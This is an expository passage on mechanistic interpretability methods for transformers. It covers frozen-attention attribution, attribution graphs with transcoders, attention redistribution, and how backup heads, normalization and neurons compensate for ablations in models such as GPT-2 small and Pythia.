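Steerling's contributions are exact because only a matrix multiplication separates its concepts from the logits. An ordinary transformer has no such stage, but researchers can make the transformer linear for a single input. They run the model once, record the values that make it nonlinear, and then recompute the output with those values fixed. These contributions are exact for the fixed version of the model. How well they predict the effect of an ablation in the real model depends on how much the ablation would change the recorded values.

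### Freezing attention in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues described this approach in 2021 for small transformers with attention heads but no feed-forward layers. The only nonlinear part of a head is the set of weights it gives to the positions, known together as the attention pattern. If a second run reuses the patterns from the first, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. (The analysis leaves out layer normalization.)

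The output is then a sum of contributions, one from each path through the layers. Suppose the token's vector is the number 1, and each of two layers has one head. The first head adds twice its input to the residual stream, and the second adds three times its input. After the first layer the stream holds 1 + 2 = 3, so the second head adds 9 and the output is 12. Of this, 1 comes straight from the token, 2 comes through the first head only, 3 through the second head only, and 6 through both.

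No activation in the model holds the 6 on its own, so a researcher can't simply set it to zero. Elhage and colleagues remove such terms by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and record the attention patterns.
2. Run it with those patterns, saving each head's output but adding nothing to the stream. The output is 1, and the saved values are 2 and 3.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the saved values in place of the heads' new outputs. The output is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, which lacks only the path through both heads. The new outputs to save are 2 and 9.
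4. Repeat with the new values. The output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12.

Each step from the third onward allows paths through one more head. Elhage and colleagues compared a two-layer model's loss at each step and found that paths through two heads made little difference.

Even in this linear setting, the effects of ablating heads aren't additive. Zeroing the first head lowers the output by 8, zeroing the second lowers it by 9, and zeroing both lowers it by 11. The interaction is −6 because each single ablation removes the path through both heads, so summing the two effects counts that path twice. The first head has a direct effect of 2 but an ablation effect of 8.

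The procedure also can't measure how one head affects another's attention pattern. The two-layer model contained induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. They find the right position only because a head in the first layer has written information about the preceding token there. With frozen patterns, the induction heads still attend to that position even when the first head's output is removed. Elhage and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the information that heads move and exclude how they determine where to attend.

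### Replacing the feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers remain nonlinear when attention is frozen, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces them with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a separate network trained to reproduce the layers' outputs from a small number of active latents, called features in the paper. Each latent applies a linear map to the residual stream at one layer to compute a number called the pre-activation. The latent's activation equals the pre-activation if that exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise. The latent then adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the reconstructed outputs of its own layer and every later layer.

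The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million latents. An average of 235 are active at each token, and the normalized reconstruction error is 21.7 percent. Such errors build up when the transcoder replaces the original layers. In an 18-layer research model, where the error was only about 11.5 percent, the version with the transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

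Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local replacement model" for each prompt. It uses the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and position, it also adds a constant, called an error node, equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. On that prompt, all its activations and logits match the original model's exactly.

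As with Steerling's residual, the local model matches the original by construction, and would do so even if its latents were random. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. Researchers can only tell whether the two models work in the same way by changing something in both.

### What an edge measures

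An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source latent s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up every linear route from source to target, whether along the residual stream or through attention heads with frozen patterns. The weight w is also the slope of the target's pre-activation with respect to the source's activation. Researchers can therefore compute it with a backward pass that treats the frozen values as constants. This is gradient attribution, which is exact here because the function between source and target is linear.

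All the edges into a latent add up to its pre-activation, so each edge is a contribution in the usual sense, but to that pre-activation instead of a logit. If every other latent keeps its value, removing the source s lowers the pre-activation of the target t by exactly A(s→t).

Because of the threshold, an edge predicts the change in a latent's pre-activation but not necessarily the change in its activation. Suppose a latent that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from a Texas latent, 2 from a latent for naming capitals and −1 from everything else. Its pre-activation is 4, and its threshold is 2. Removing the Texas latent lowers the pre-activation to 1, as the edge predicts, but this is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 4 to 0. An ablation can also push an inactive latent over its threshold. By default the graph contains only active latents, so an inactive backup such as component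 C in the earlier three-component example wouldn't appear in it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behavior explained by roughly 20 percent. Researchers then manually group the remaining latents by apparent role.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It may identify Texas and then recall its capital, or it may have memorized a similar sentence.

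The graph contains evidence of both a two-step path to the answer and a shortcut that operates alongside it. In the two-step path, latents for Dallas promote latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" promote a group that favors naming some capital. Both the Texas and capital-naming groups then promote latents for saying "Austin".

If this structure is correct, suppressing the Dallas latents should weaken the Texas and "Austin" latents but leave the capital-naming group mostly unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" latents should weaken the capital-naming and "Austin" groups but not the Texas group. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the groups and their labels before they tested these predictions in the original model.

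A cross-layer latent writes to many layers, which complicates the test. If a researcher adds its altered output at layers 2 and 3, and layer 3 already responds to the change at layer 2, part of the effect is counted twice. The team avoided this with constrained patching. They chose a range of layers, took the feed-forward outputs from the intact run, adjusted them by the change in the latent's output, and held them at those values. Feed-forward layers after the range responded freely, but attention patterns kept their recorded values throughout.

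The range determines how much compensation the experiment can detect. In the earlier three-component example, the experiment would measure A's direct effect of 3 if the range included C, and its ablation effect of 1 if the range ended before C.

The latents in the original model changed as predicted. Suppressing the Dallas group made the model output other state capitals, and suppressing the capital-naming group made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. Lindsey and colleagues found California latents by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas group in the Dallas prompt and activated the California group, the model output "Sacramento".

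The "Sacramento" result is the strongest evidence for the two-step account, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce the capital of California. Some of the internal changes are weaker evidence, because the method almost guarantees them. Ameisen and colleagues note that when attention is frozen, suppressing one latent automatically has its predicted direct effect on the next one. The drop in the Texas latents is therefore a much weaker test than the later drop in the "Austin" latents or the change in the answer.

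These interventions also go further than an ablation. The researchers set activations to negative multiples of their original values, although active latents are normally positive. In an additive model, changing an activation from a to −a has twice the effect of changing it to zero. Ameisen and colleagues often needed negative values to change the output meaningfully, and they suspect that their latents capture only part of the relevant mechanisms. In their case studies, they usually tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. The experiments therefore support the direction of the predicted effects much better than their size.

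Other models seem to answer the question in a similar way. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the interpretation of such graphs, describes earlier work that found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released a library that outside researchers can use on popular open-weight models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a public transcoder with about 2.5 million latents to study the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, again with attention frozen.

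Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples, including the Dallas prompt, from these successes.

### Predicted and observed effects

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs on 20 prompts by ablating every latent in the graph and measuring the change in the latents downstream. They compared each change with an influence score, which combines the strengths of all paths between the two latents. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs in the same order. This is good evidence that the graph can identify which latents affect which others. But the influence score ignores the signs of the edges, and the comparison used the absolute size of each change, so the correlation can't show whether the graph predicts increases and decreases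 correctly.

Predicting the whole pattern of changes is harder. In the 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects at each later layer. After one layer, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The normalized mean squared error was about 0.4, where 0 means a perfect match. Both measures got much worse over further layers, and the predicted sizes worsened more than the directions. The researchers suspect that frozen normalization causes much of the error in size, because the original model can rescale the stream after a change and partly offset it.

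These figures are consistent with the success of the Dallas experiments, which required only that large changes to whole groups of latents push the answer in the right direction. Predicting how far a logit will fall when one early latent is set to zero requires accuracy over many layers, which the local model lacks. Both models in the comparison also used frozen attention, so even the result one layer later excludes any error from changes in attention.

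### What frozen attention hides

For some prompts, the main computation is the choice of where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. An induction head would attend to "Sally" because it came after the earlier "Aunt".

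A multiple-choice question causes a similar problem. Asked when World War II ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a latent active on tokens following "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues then found three latents that seem to mark correct answers, and their interventions confirmed that these latents matter. The latents probably affect the output by drawing attention to the right option, but the researchers describe this explanation as conjecture.

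The interventions also freeze attention, so they can't reveal what the graph misses by freezing it. If removing a latent would have changed where a head attends, neither the graph nor the experiment includes that change. When the model answered "Sacramento", it was therefore still attending exactly as it had on the original Dallas prompt.

### When attention moves to a duplicate

Attention can also compensate for an ablation. A head computes a score for each position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one score falls, the other weights must rise. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can hide a position's importance when another position carries the same information.

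Suppose a head gives equal scores to two positions and a much lower score to a third, so the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and approximately 0. The first two positions each supply a value of 1 and the third supplies 0, so the head outputs 1.

| Intervention | Weights | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | |
| Set the first value to zero, weights frozen | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
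| Remove the first score | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove the second score | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both scores | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the first two positions contributes 0.5, so removing one value with the weights frozen changes the output by exactly 0.5. Removing one score has no effect, because all the attention moves to the duplicate. The interaction between the two scores is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1.

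Gradient attribution also misses the importance of these scores. If sⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the score is

sⱼ · (gⱼ − Σ gₖsₖ), summed over all positions k

Raising a score changes the head's output only to the extent that the score's position supplies something different from the head's current average. In the example, the position supplies 1 and the average is also 1, so the slope is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Earlier components that helped produce the score therefore get no credit through it.

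Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern in language models by removing a head's two largest scores, both separately and together. They measured the change inside the head so that other components couldn't compensate. Removing both scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects.

Their method, GIM, changes only the gradient calculation, not the model's ordinary run. It computes the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. If the three scores are 4, 4 and 0, the slope for the first score is about 0.0045 with the ordinary weights. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 raises the third position's weight from 0.9 to 6.3 percent, and the same formula then gives a slope of about 0.030. This helps because the third position's value differs from the other two. If all three values were 1, the slope would be zero at any temperature.

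GIM also treats the normalization factor as a constant and divides the gradient by 2 wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities. Without that division, each quantity would get credit for the whole product.

To evaluate GIM, Edin and colleagues ranked input tokens by importance and replaced them cumulatively with spaces. Replacing the top-ranked tokens should change the output a lot, and replacing the lowest-ranked ones only a little. With Llama 3.2 1B on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the average relative drop for top-ranked tokens was 0.62 with GIM and 0.39 with ordinary gradients. For the lowest-ranked tokens, it was 0.26 with GIM and 0.56 with ordinary gradients. Across seven models and six datasets, GIM scored best in most cases, but an earlier method, AttnLRP, beat it in several. When the team ranked internal components instead of tokens, GIM did best in early layers, but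 another gradient method did slightly better in later ones.

Edin and colleagues say they can't establish what caused the improvement. It may come from correcting for redistributed attention, but changing the temperature also alters the gradients in other ways. The change sometimes made the results worse for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than those of the other models. The team had no firm explanation for this.

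A component may deserve credit even when removing it changes nothing. Edin and colleagues compare the two positions to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Either shot alone would have been fatal, yet both soldiers are responsible. They give no credit to a component that starts contributing only after an ablation, since it played no part in the original output. This is a reasonable way to describe the intact run, but if only one score is removed, the correct prediction is zero change, and a method that gives that score a large value will be wrong.

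### Tracing where attention scores come from

Explaining an attention pattern means breaking down the scores behind it. A score is the product of a query from the current position and a key from a position the head may attend to, and each is a sum over earlier components. If the query is 1 + 1 and the key is 1 + 1, the score is 4. Removing one part of either the query or the key lowers the score by 2, but removing one part of each lowers it by 3, not 4. The score therefore splits naturally into pairs of components, one from the query and one from the key, rather than single components. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the number of pairs grows quadratically. With 235 active latents at each of two positions, a single score has 55,225 pairs.

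*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) avoids the pairs by holding one side fixed. With the query fixed, a score is a sum with one term for each component that wrote to the other position. The paper's method, UNPACK, traces these terms backward through the model until all the credit reaches the input tokens. One version traces only keys, and another divides the credit equally among keys, queries and values. The equal split is a convention, since the product doesn't determine how much credit each factor gets.

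Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on sentences like the one about Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, the correct name received the most credit of any token in 97 of 100 prompts. The method also recovered three known links between groups of heads and identified whether each ran through keys, queries or values. In all five Pythia models they tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the first mention of the repeated name kept its credit while the second lost it. This didn't happen in control sentences with three different names.

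UNPACK computes its credits from one ordinary run of the model, so they are contributions, not measured effects. Chen and colleagues checked the underlying scores with separate knockout experiments and found that the scores predicted causal effects across the Pythia models. But a component can contribute heavily to an attention score that has a duplicate. In the example with two equal scores, removing that component could eliminate one score and still leave the head's output at 1.

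## GPT-2 small: attention heads with backups

In GPT-2 small, several attention heads copy the same name to the output, and some of them contribute more when others are removed. Researchers have studied these heads since 2022 with a single task, in which the model must predict the next name in a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the competing name is the subject, "John". Performance is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the competing name.

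### The 2022 circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured an average margin of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3 percent of them. One can solve the task by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The team identified 26 heads that together do roughly this. Some detect that "John" has occurred before, and others use this to make later heads attend less to "John". The last heads in the chain, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

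The team found the name movers by working backward from the logits. For each head, they replaced its output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and held all other heads at their intact values. They let the feed-forward layers respond, so the result includes the head's direct effect and any effect that passes through those layers. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 supported the right name most strongly. The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero. On average, these heads gave the right name 59 percent of their attention. To check that they copy names in general, the team passed the vectors of many names through each head's output map. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

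Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are negative name movers, which also attend to the right name but lower its logit.

Surprisingly, the margin fell by only 5 percent when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers together. They repeated the search for direct effects in the ablated model and found other heads now pushing the output toward the right name. They labeled eight of these backup name movers, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers, while the rest attend partly or mainly to the subject. The team suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, but they didn't test this.

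Comparing a circuit with the intact model can't show whether the circuit is missing backup heads. A smaller circuit without the backups or the negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit differed by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares the results. Even the 26-head circuit failed this test for some sets of heads, with differences of up to 3.09.

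### Where the lost contribution comes back

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues measured what each group of heads contributes to the margin before and after zero-ablating the name movers. They used 96 sentences from one template and repeated the experiment with four random samples. The row for everything else is the margin minus the total for all heads.

| Source | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
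|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| Everything else | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
| Margin | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The name movers contributed 2.52 to a margin of 2.57, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28, so compensation was about 2.24. The backups, whose contribution tripled, supplied half of this. The other half came from the remaining 133 heads, which together lowered the margin before the ablation and slightly raised it afterward. By Gong and colleagues' figures, these heads did as much to preserve the margin as the backups, although the researchers credit the backups.

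The negative name movers probably account for a large part of that second half. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes replacing the signal these heads receive from the name movers with one from a three-name sentence. Both negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names. Since they lower the logit of any name they attend to, they now lowered both logits by similar amounts and no longer reduced the margin. This part of the compensation therefore comes from a loss of opposition, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes as the explanation for apparent self-repair.

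Separate measurements in *Mechanistic Tomography* support this reading. Mean-ablating the two negative heads raised the margin by 2.27 when the name movers were present, but by only 0.44 when the name movers were gone. The interaction between the name movers and the negative heads was 1.83, compared with 1.08 between the name movers and the backups. When predicting the effect of removing mixed sets of heads, adding the negative-head interaction alone cut the average error from 0.39 to 0.26, while adding the backup interaction alone cut it only to 0.38.

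The eight backups also differ from one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads by replacing their values with those from a three-name sentence. Ablating the name movers increased the effect of removing head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 switched from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But the effects of three of the four backups that most resemble name movers hardly changed, with interactions of at most 0.02. These three seem to work alongside the name movers rather than replace them.

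Even so, the backups as a group matter much more once the name movers are gone. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the eight backups from the intact model lowered the margin by 0.30. Removing them after the name movers lowered it by a further 1.02, for a joint loss of 1.30. That is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven heads' separate effects, 0.67. The model still got 71 percent of the sentences right without any of the eleven, so they are not its only way of doing the task.

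### Measuring each head twice

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows after the removal of a primary set S, here the three name movers. If z is the list of logits from the intact model, and z(u), z(S) and z(S+u) are the logits after the corresponding ablations, the score of a remaining head u is

growth(u) = M[z(S) − z(S+u)] − M[z − z(u)]

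M turns a list of logit changes v, one for each token in the vocabulary, into a single size:

M(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², summed over all tokens i and averaged over sentences

where pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. M is therefore a variance. It is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, and it gives little weight to tokens that the model considers unlikely.

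Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. Ablating a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.1 when the name movers are present and by 0.5 when they are absent, without changing the logit of "John". The sizes of these two effects are 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0016 and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.04, so the growth is 0.0384. A head whose ablation has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

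The score can be computed without specifying the right answer. But squaring discards the direction of the effect, so a head that becomes more harmful after the primary set is removed can score as highly as one that becomes more helpful.

### Why a single ablation can miss a backup

In the earlier three-component example, the backup wrote nothing until component A was gone. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be just as hard to detect when it is fully active. They construct a model whose logits are

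z = base + [q + (1 − q)b]w

where w is a list of logit changes favoring the right answer, b is the backup's activation, and q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it isn't. A second candidate, n, doesn't appear in the formula at all. Both b and n equal 1 in the intact model.

When the primary set is present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and the slope with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n, so activation, slope and single-ablation effect again don't distinguish b from n. When the primary set is removed, the bracket equals b. Ablating b then removes w entirely, while ablating n still has no effect.

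The proof shows only that a model with perfectly hidden backups can exist. The backups in GPT-2 small are not perfectly hidden, because they already contribute 0.57 in the intact model. The proof also covers only scores that consider each head in isolation, so comparing heads with one another might still reveal a backup.

In the Möbius expansion, the growth in head u's effect when S is ablated is exactly the sum of the interactions between u and each non-empty subset of S. The joint effect of ablating S and u includes every term among those heads. Subtracting the effect of ablating S removes the terms that don't involve u, and subtracting u's single effect then leaves only the interactions. With three name movers, there are seven: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. Ablating u once with S intact and once with S ablated measures the sum of these terms, but not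 the individual terms, which may partly cancel each other.

### Recovering the documented backups

To test the method, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set and checked where the eight documented backups appeared. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head and would average 0.5 if the ranking were random.

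| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient attribution in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

An average backup has about 8 of the 133 other heads ranked above it at 0.941, compared with about 45 at 0.665. Only four of the eight backups appear in the ranking's top eight, so it is still not a reliable way to list them.

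Most of the gain comes from comparing effects before and after the name movers are removed. Measuring effects only after removal also gives high scores to heads that were important all along. The best gradient method rises from 0.665 to 0.938 with the same subtraction, so how the effects are estimated matters much less. Higher-order interactions also add little here, since a version of the score that keeps only interactions with single name movers reaches 0.927, with about twice as many runs.

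The test somewhat favors the method, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by examining the model after removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list using only the intact model. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little, and three of them are documented backups. Growth scored 0.983 on this list, and single ablation scored 0.444.

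A much simpler method does almost as well on the original list. It ranks heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers' output across inputs, and it reaches an AUC of 0.93. An analyst who already knows the name movers can therefore find most of their backups in GPT-2 small without ablating anything. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the ranking compares heads with one another.

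The team also checked whether any equally disruptive ablation would expose the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the logits. Using each of these as the primary set gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. This is strong evidence that the growth depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the ablation disturbs the model.

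Normalization doesn't explain the growth either. With its scale factors held at their values from the intact model, the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth, and the AUC rose to 0.983. The choice of replacement value made little difference to the AUC, which was 0.974 with mean ablation and 0.961 with resample ablation.

### Stopping the backups from responding

A head's effect can grow without that head being responsible for the recovery. To test whether the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their intact outputs, so that they couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. So the backups' response helps preserve the margin, but the loss is only about half of the 1.11 rise in their contribution. Later heads and the final normalization may have made up some of the difference.

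Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth scores caused a loss of 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads. But a large loss doesn't show that the frozen heads are backups, because freezing the top eight heads from the best intact-model gradient method caused a loss of 1.36, and those eight included none of the documented backups.

Gong and colleagues also compared removing their top eight heads with removing the documented backups, and removed the name movers in both cases. The resulting margins differed by an average of 0.99 per sentence, compared with 1.24 for randomly chosen heads, so the margins matched only modestly better than chance. The overall output distributions matched better, with a divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads. Gong and colleagues call the match between the two removals close.

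### Results on other mechanisms and models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so the wider tests are less direct. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues tested four primary sets with three kinds of prompt each, freezing the candidate heads one at a time to measure how much of the recovery each caused. The rank correlation between the growth scores and these measurements was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so growth is a poor predictor of how much an individual head restores.

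The team then studied induction heads in eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. They removed the four strongest induction heads together with the ten heads that scored highest for growth, and measured how much this reduced each model's ability to continue repeated sequences of random tokens. The reduction was larger than with ten random heads in all eight models, by an average factor of 6.7. The average is about 3.6 without Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had a factor of 22.5.

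The best gradient method for the intact model did slightly better on average, at 6.9. This may be because the test measures the total damage from removing all the heads, so a method can score well by finding heads that were important from the start as well as backups. The results show that conditional co-ablation finds important heads in other models, but they don't show that it finds backups there better than simpler methods do.

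### Choosing the primary set

Conditional co-ablation requires an analyst to supply the primary set first. In GPT-2 small, an incomplete set is good enough, since a single name mover gives an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads lowers the AUC more than leaving out name movers does. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowers it to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74.

Single ablations are a poor way to choose the set, because compensation hides the effects of the primary heads too. The separate effects of the three name movers add up to only 0.30. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that inserting head 9.9's original value into a run on a three-name sentence raised the margin by 2.58, more than inserting any other head's value did. Replacing head 9.9's value in the original run lowered the margin by 0.29, which ranked it twelfth.

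Contributions are a better guide here because the name movers account for nearly the whole margin. When Gong and colleagues compiled their second list of backups, they recovered exactly the three name movers by taking the largest contributors among heads that attend to the right name and can copy it. That search relied on knowing that the task involves copying a name. An analyst studying a behavior that nobody has yet explained would have to choose the primary set without such a criterion.

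## Compensation in other models: heads, layers and single neurons

Language models trained without dropout also compensate for ablations, so dropout can't fully explain the effect, although Wang and colleagues suspected that it produced GPT-2 small's backup heads. Researchers disagree about whether the compensation comes mainly from dormant backups that become active or from components that were already counteracting the ablated one and do so less once it is removed.

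### Whole layers on factual prompts

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They applied resample ablation to one whole attention or feed-forward layer at a time and compared every layer's contribution to the top prediction before and after.

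In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads. After the ablation, late feed-forward layers also lowered the logit of the top prediction less than they had before.

At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The response was most regular after ablations of attention layer 23 of 32, where the layer's contribution on a prompt predicted 92 percent of the variation in how much the later layers restored. But almost all of that restoration came from feed-forward layers subtracting less from the logit. Larger contributions from other attention layers, which gave the effect its name, mattered more after ablations of earlier layers.

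### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of a whole layer, and used a broader sample of text than factual prompts. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data, resample-ablating one head at a time, and repeated the experiment with other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. Because a head contributes little on most tokens, they averaged the compensation for its removal over the 2 percent of tokens where its contribution was largest.

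Compensation was positive for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M, a head's contribution hardly predicted the effect of ablating it, even though the head often contributed a lot. On some tokens compensation exceeded the contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token. An average compensation rate therefore cannot be used to correct the result of a single ablation. Rushing and Nanda doubted that one mechanism could explain all these results.

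Compensation also occurred when heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B were removed. In that model, the heads and neurons of a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after a last-layer head. The normalization must have restored part of the logit.

### How rescaling restores a logit

In a hypothetical model, three components write to a two-dimensional stream. The final normalization rescales the stream to a length of 10, and the logit is the first coordinate of the result.

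| Component | Writes | Contribution, intact | Contribution without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| B | (2, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| C | (1, 3) | 1 | 2 |
| Total | (8, 6) | 8 | 6 |

The intact stream already has a length of 10, so normalization leaves it unchanged and the logit is 8. Without A, the stream is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so normalization doubles it to (6, 8) and the logit is 6. B and C write the same output as before, but their contributions double. A's contribution is 5 and its ablation effect is 8 − 6 = 2, so compensation is 5 − 2 = 3.

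Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a component with only the final normalization after it. If S is the normalization's divisor in the intact run and S′ its divisor after the ablation, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × intact logit + (S/S′) × change in contribution

In the example, S/S′ is 2 and the contribution changes by −5, so the logit changes by 1 × 8 − 2 × 5 = −2. The first term can be large because it scales the whole logit, not just one component's share. Removing a real head changes the scale far less than removing A does here, but a ratio of 1.02 still adds 0.2 to a margin of 10. The ratio exceeds 1 when the removed component wrote in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing one that wrote strongly against the rest would lengthen the stream and shrink every other contribution.

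Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores about 30 percent of a head's contribution. The figure is rough because some tokens gave extreme percentages, so they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 percent before averaging. They acknowledge that the result might partly mean that rescaling restored more than the whole contribution on 30 percent of tokens. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the figure as a share of the compensation, which is a different quantity. If a model restores 60 percent of a head's contribution in total, 30 percent of the contribution is half of the compensation.

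Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the compensation to single neurons in the last feed-forward layer. Many of the neurons that responded most had been lowering the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less once the head was removed. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that responded most restored at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40 percent of the cases examined. Which neurons respond most depends on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten on more than 16 percent of tokens, so freezing a small fixed set of neurons wouldn't prevent this compensation.

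### A contribution that later heads erase

When a dormant backup takes over for a removed component, the small ablation effect is misleading, but the component's contribution correctly describes the intact run. The contribution is misleading instead when later components erase what an earlier one wrote, because the earlier component's contribution is large even though much of it never reaches the output.

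Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a small transformer with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output was still in the stream at each later point. If h is the vector that the head wrote and r is the stream, the measure is

r·h / |h|²

which is 1 when h is fully present and 0 when nothing of it remains. For head 0.2, the value stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1 and then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2, and together they removed 91 percent of its output.

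To check that the six heads were responding to head 0.2, the researchers subtracted head 0.2's output from the information those heads copied, but left it in the stream. The measure then stayed at 0.91. They also compared contributions to the margin between the model's two most likely tokens, and found that the six heads took away about 0.61 logits for every logit head 0.2 contributed.

The paper also gives four prompts on which head 0.2 has a misleadingly large contribution. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and head 0.2 appears to favor "bottom" over "top". But its contribution hardly changed when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, so it favors "bottom" whatever the prompt. This problem is separate from erasure, and only the earlier measurements demonstrate erasure.

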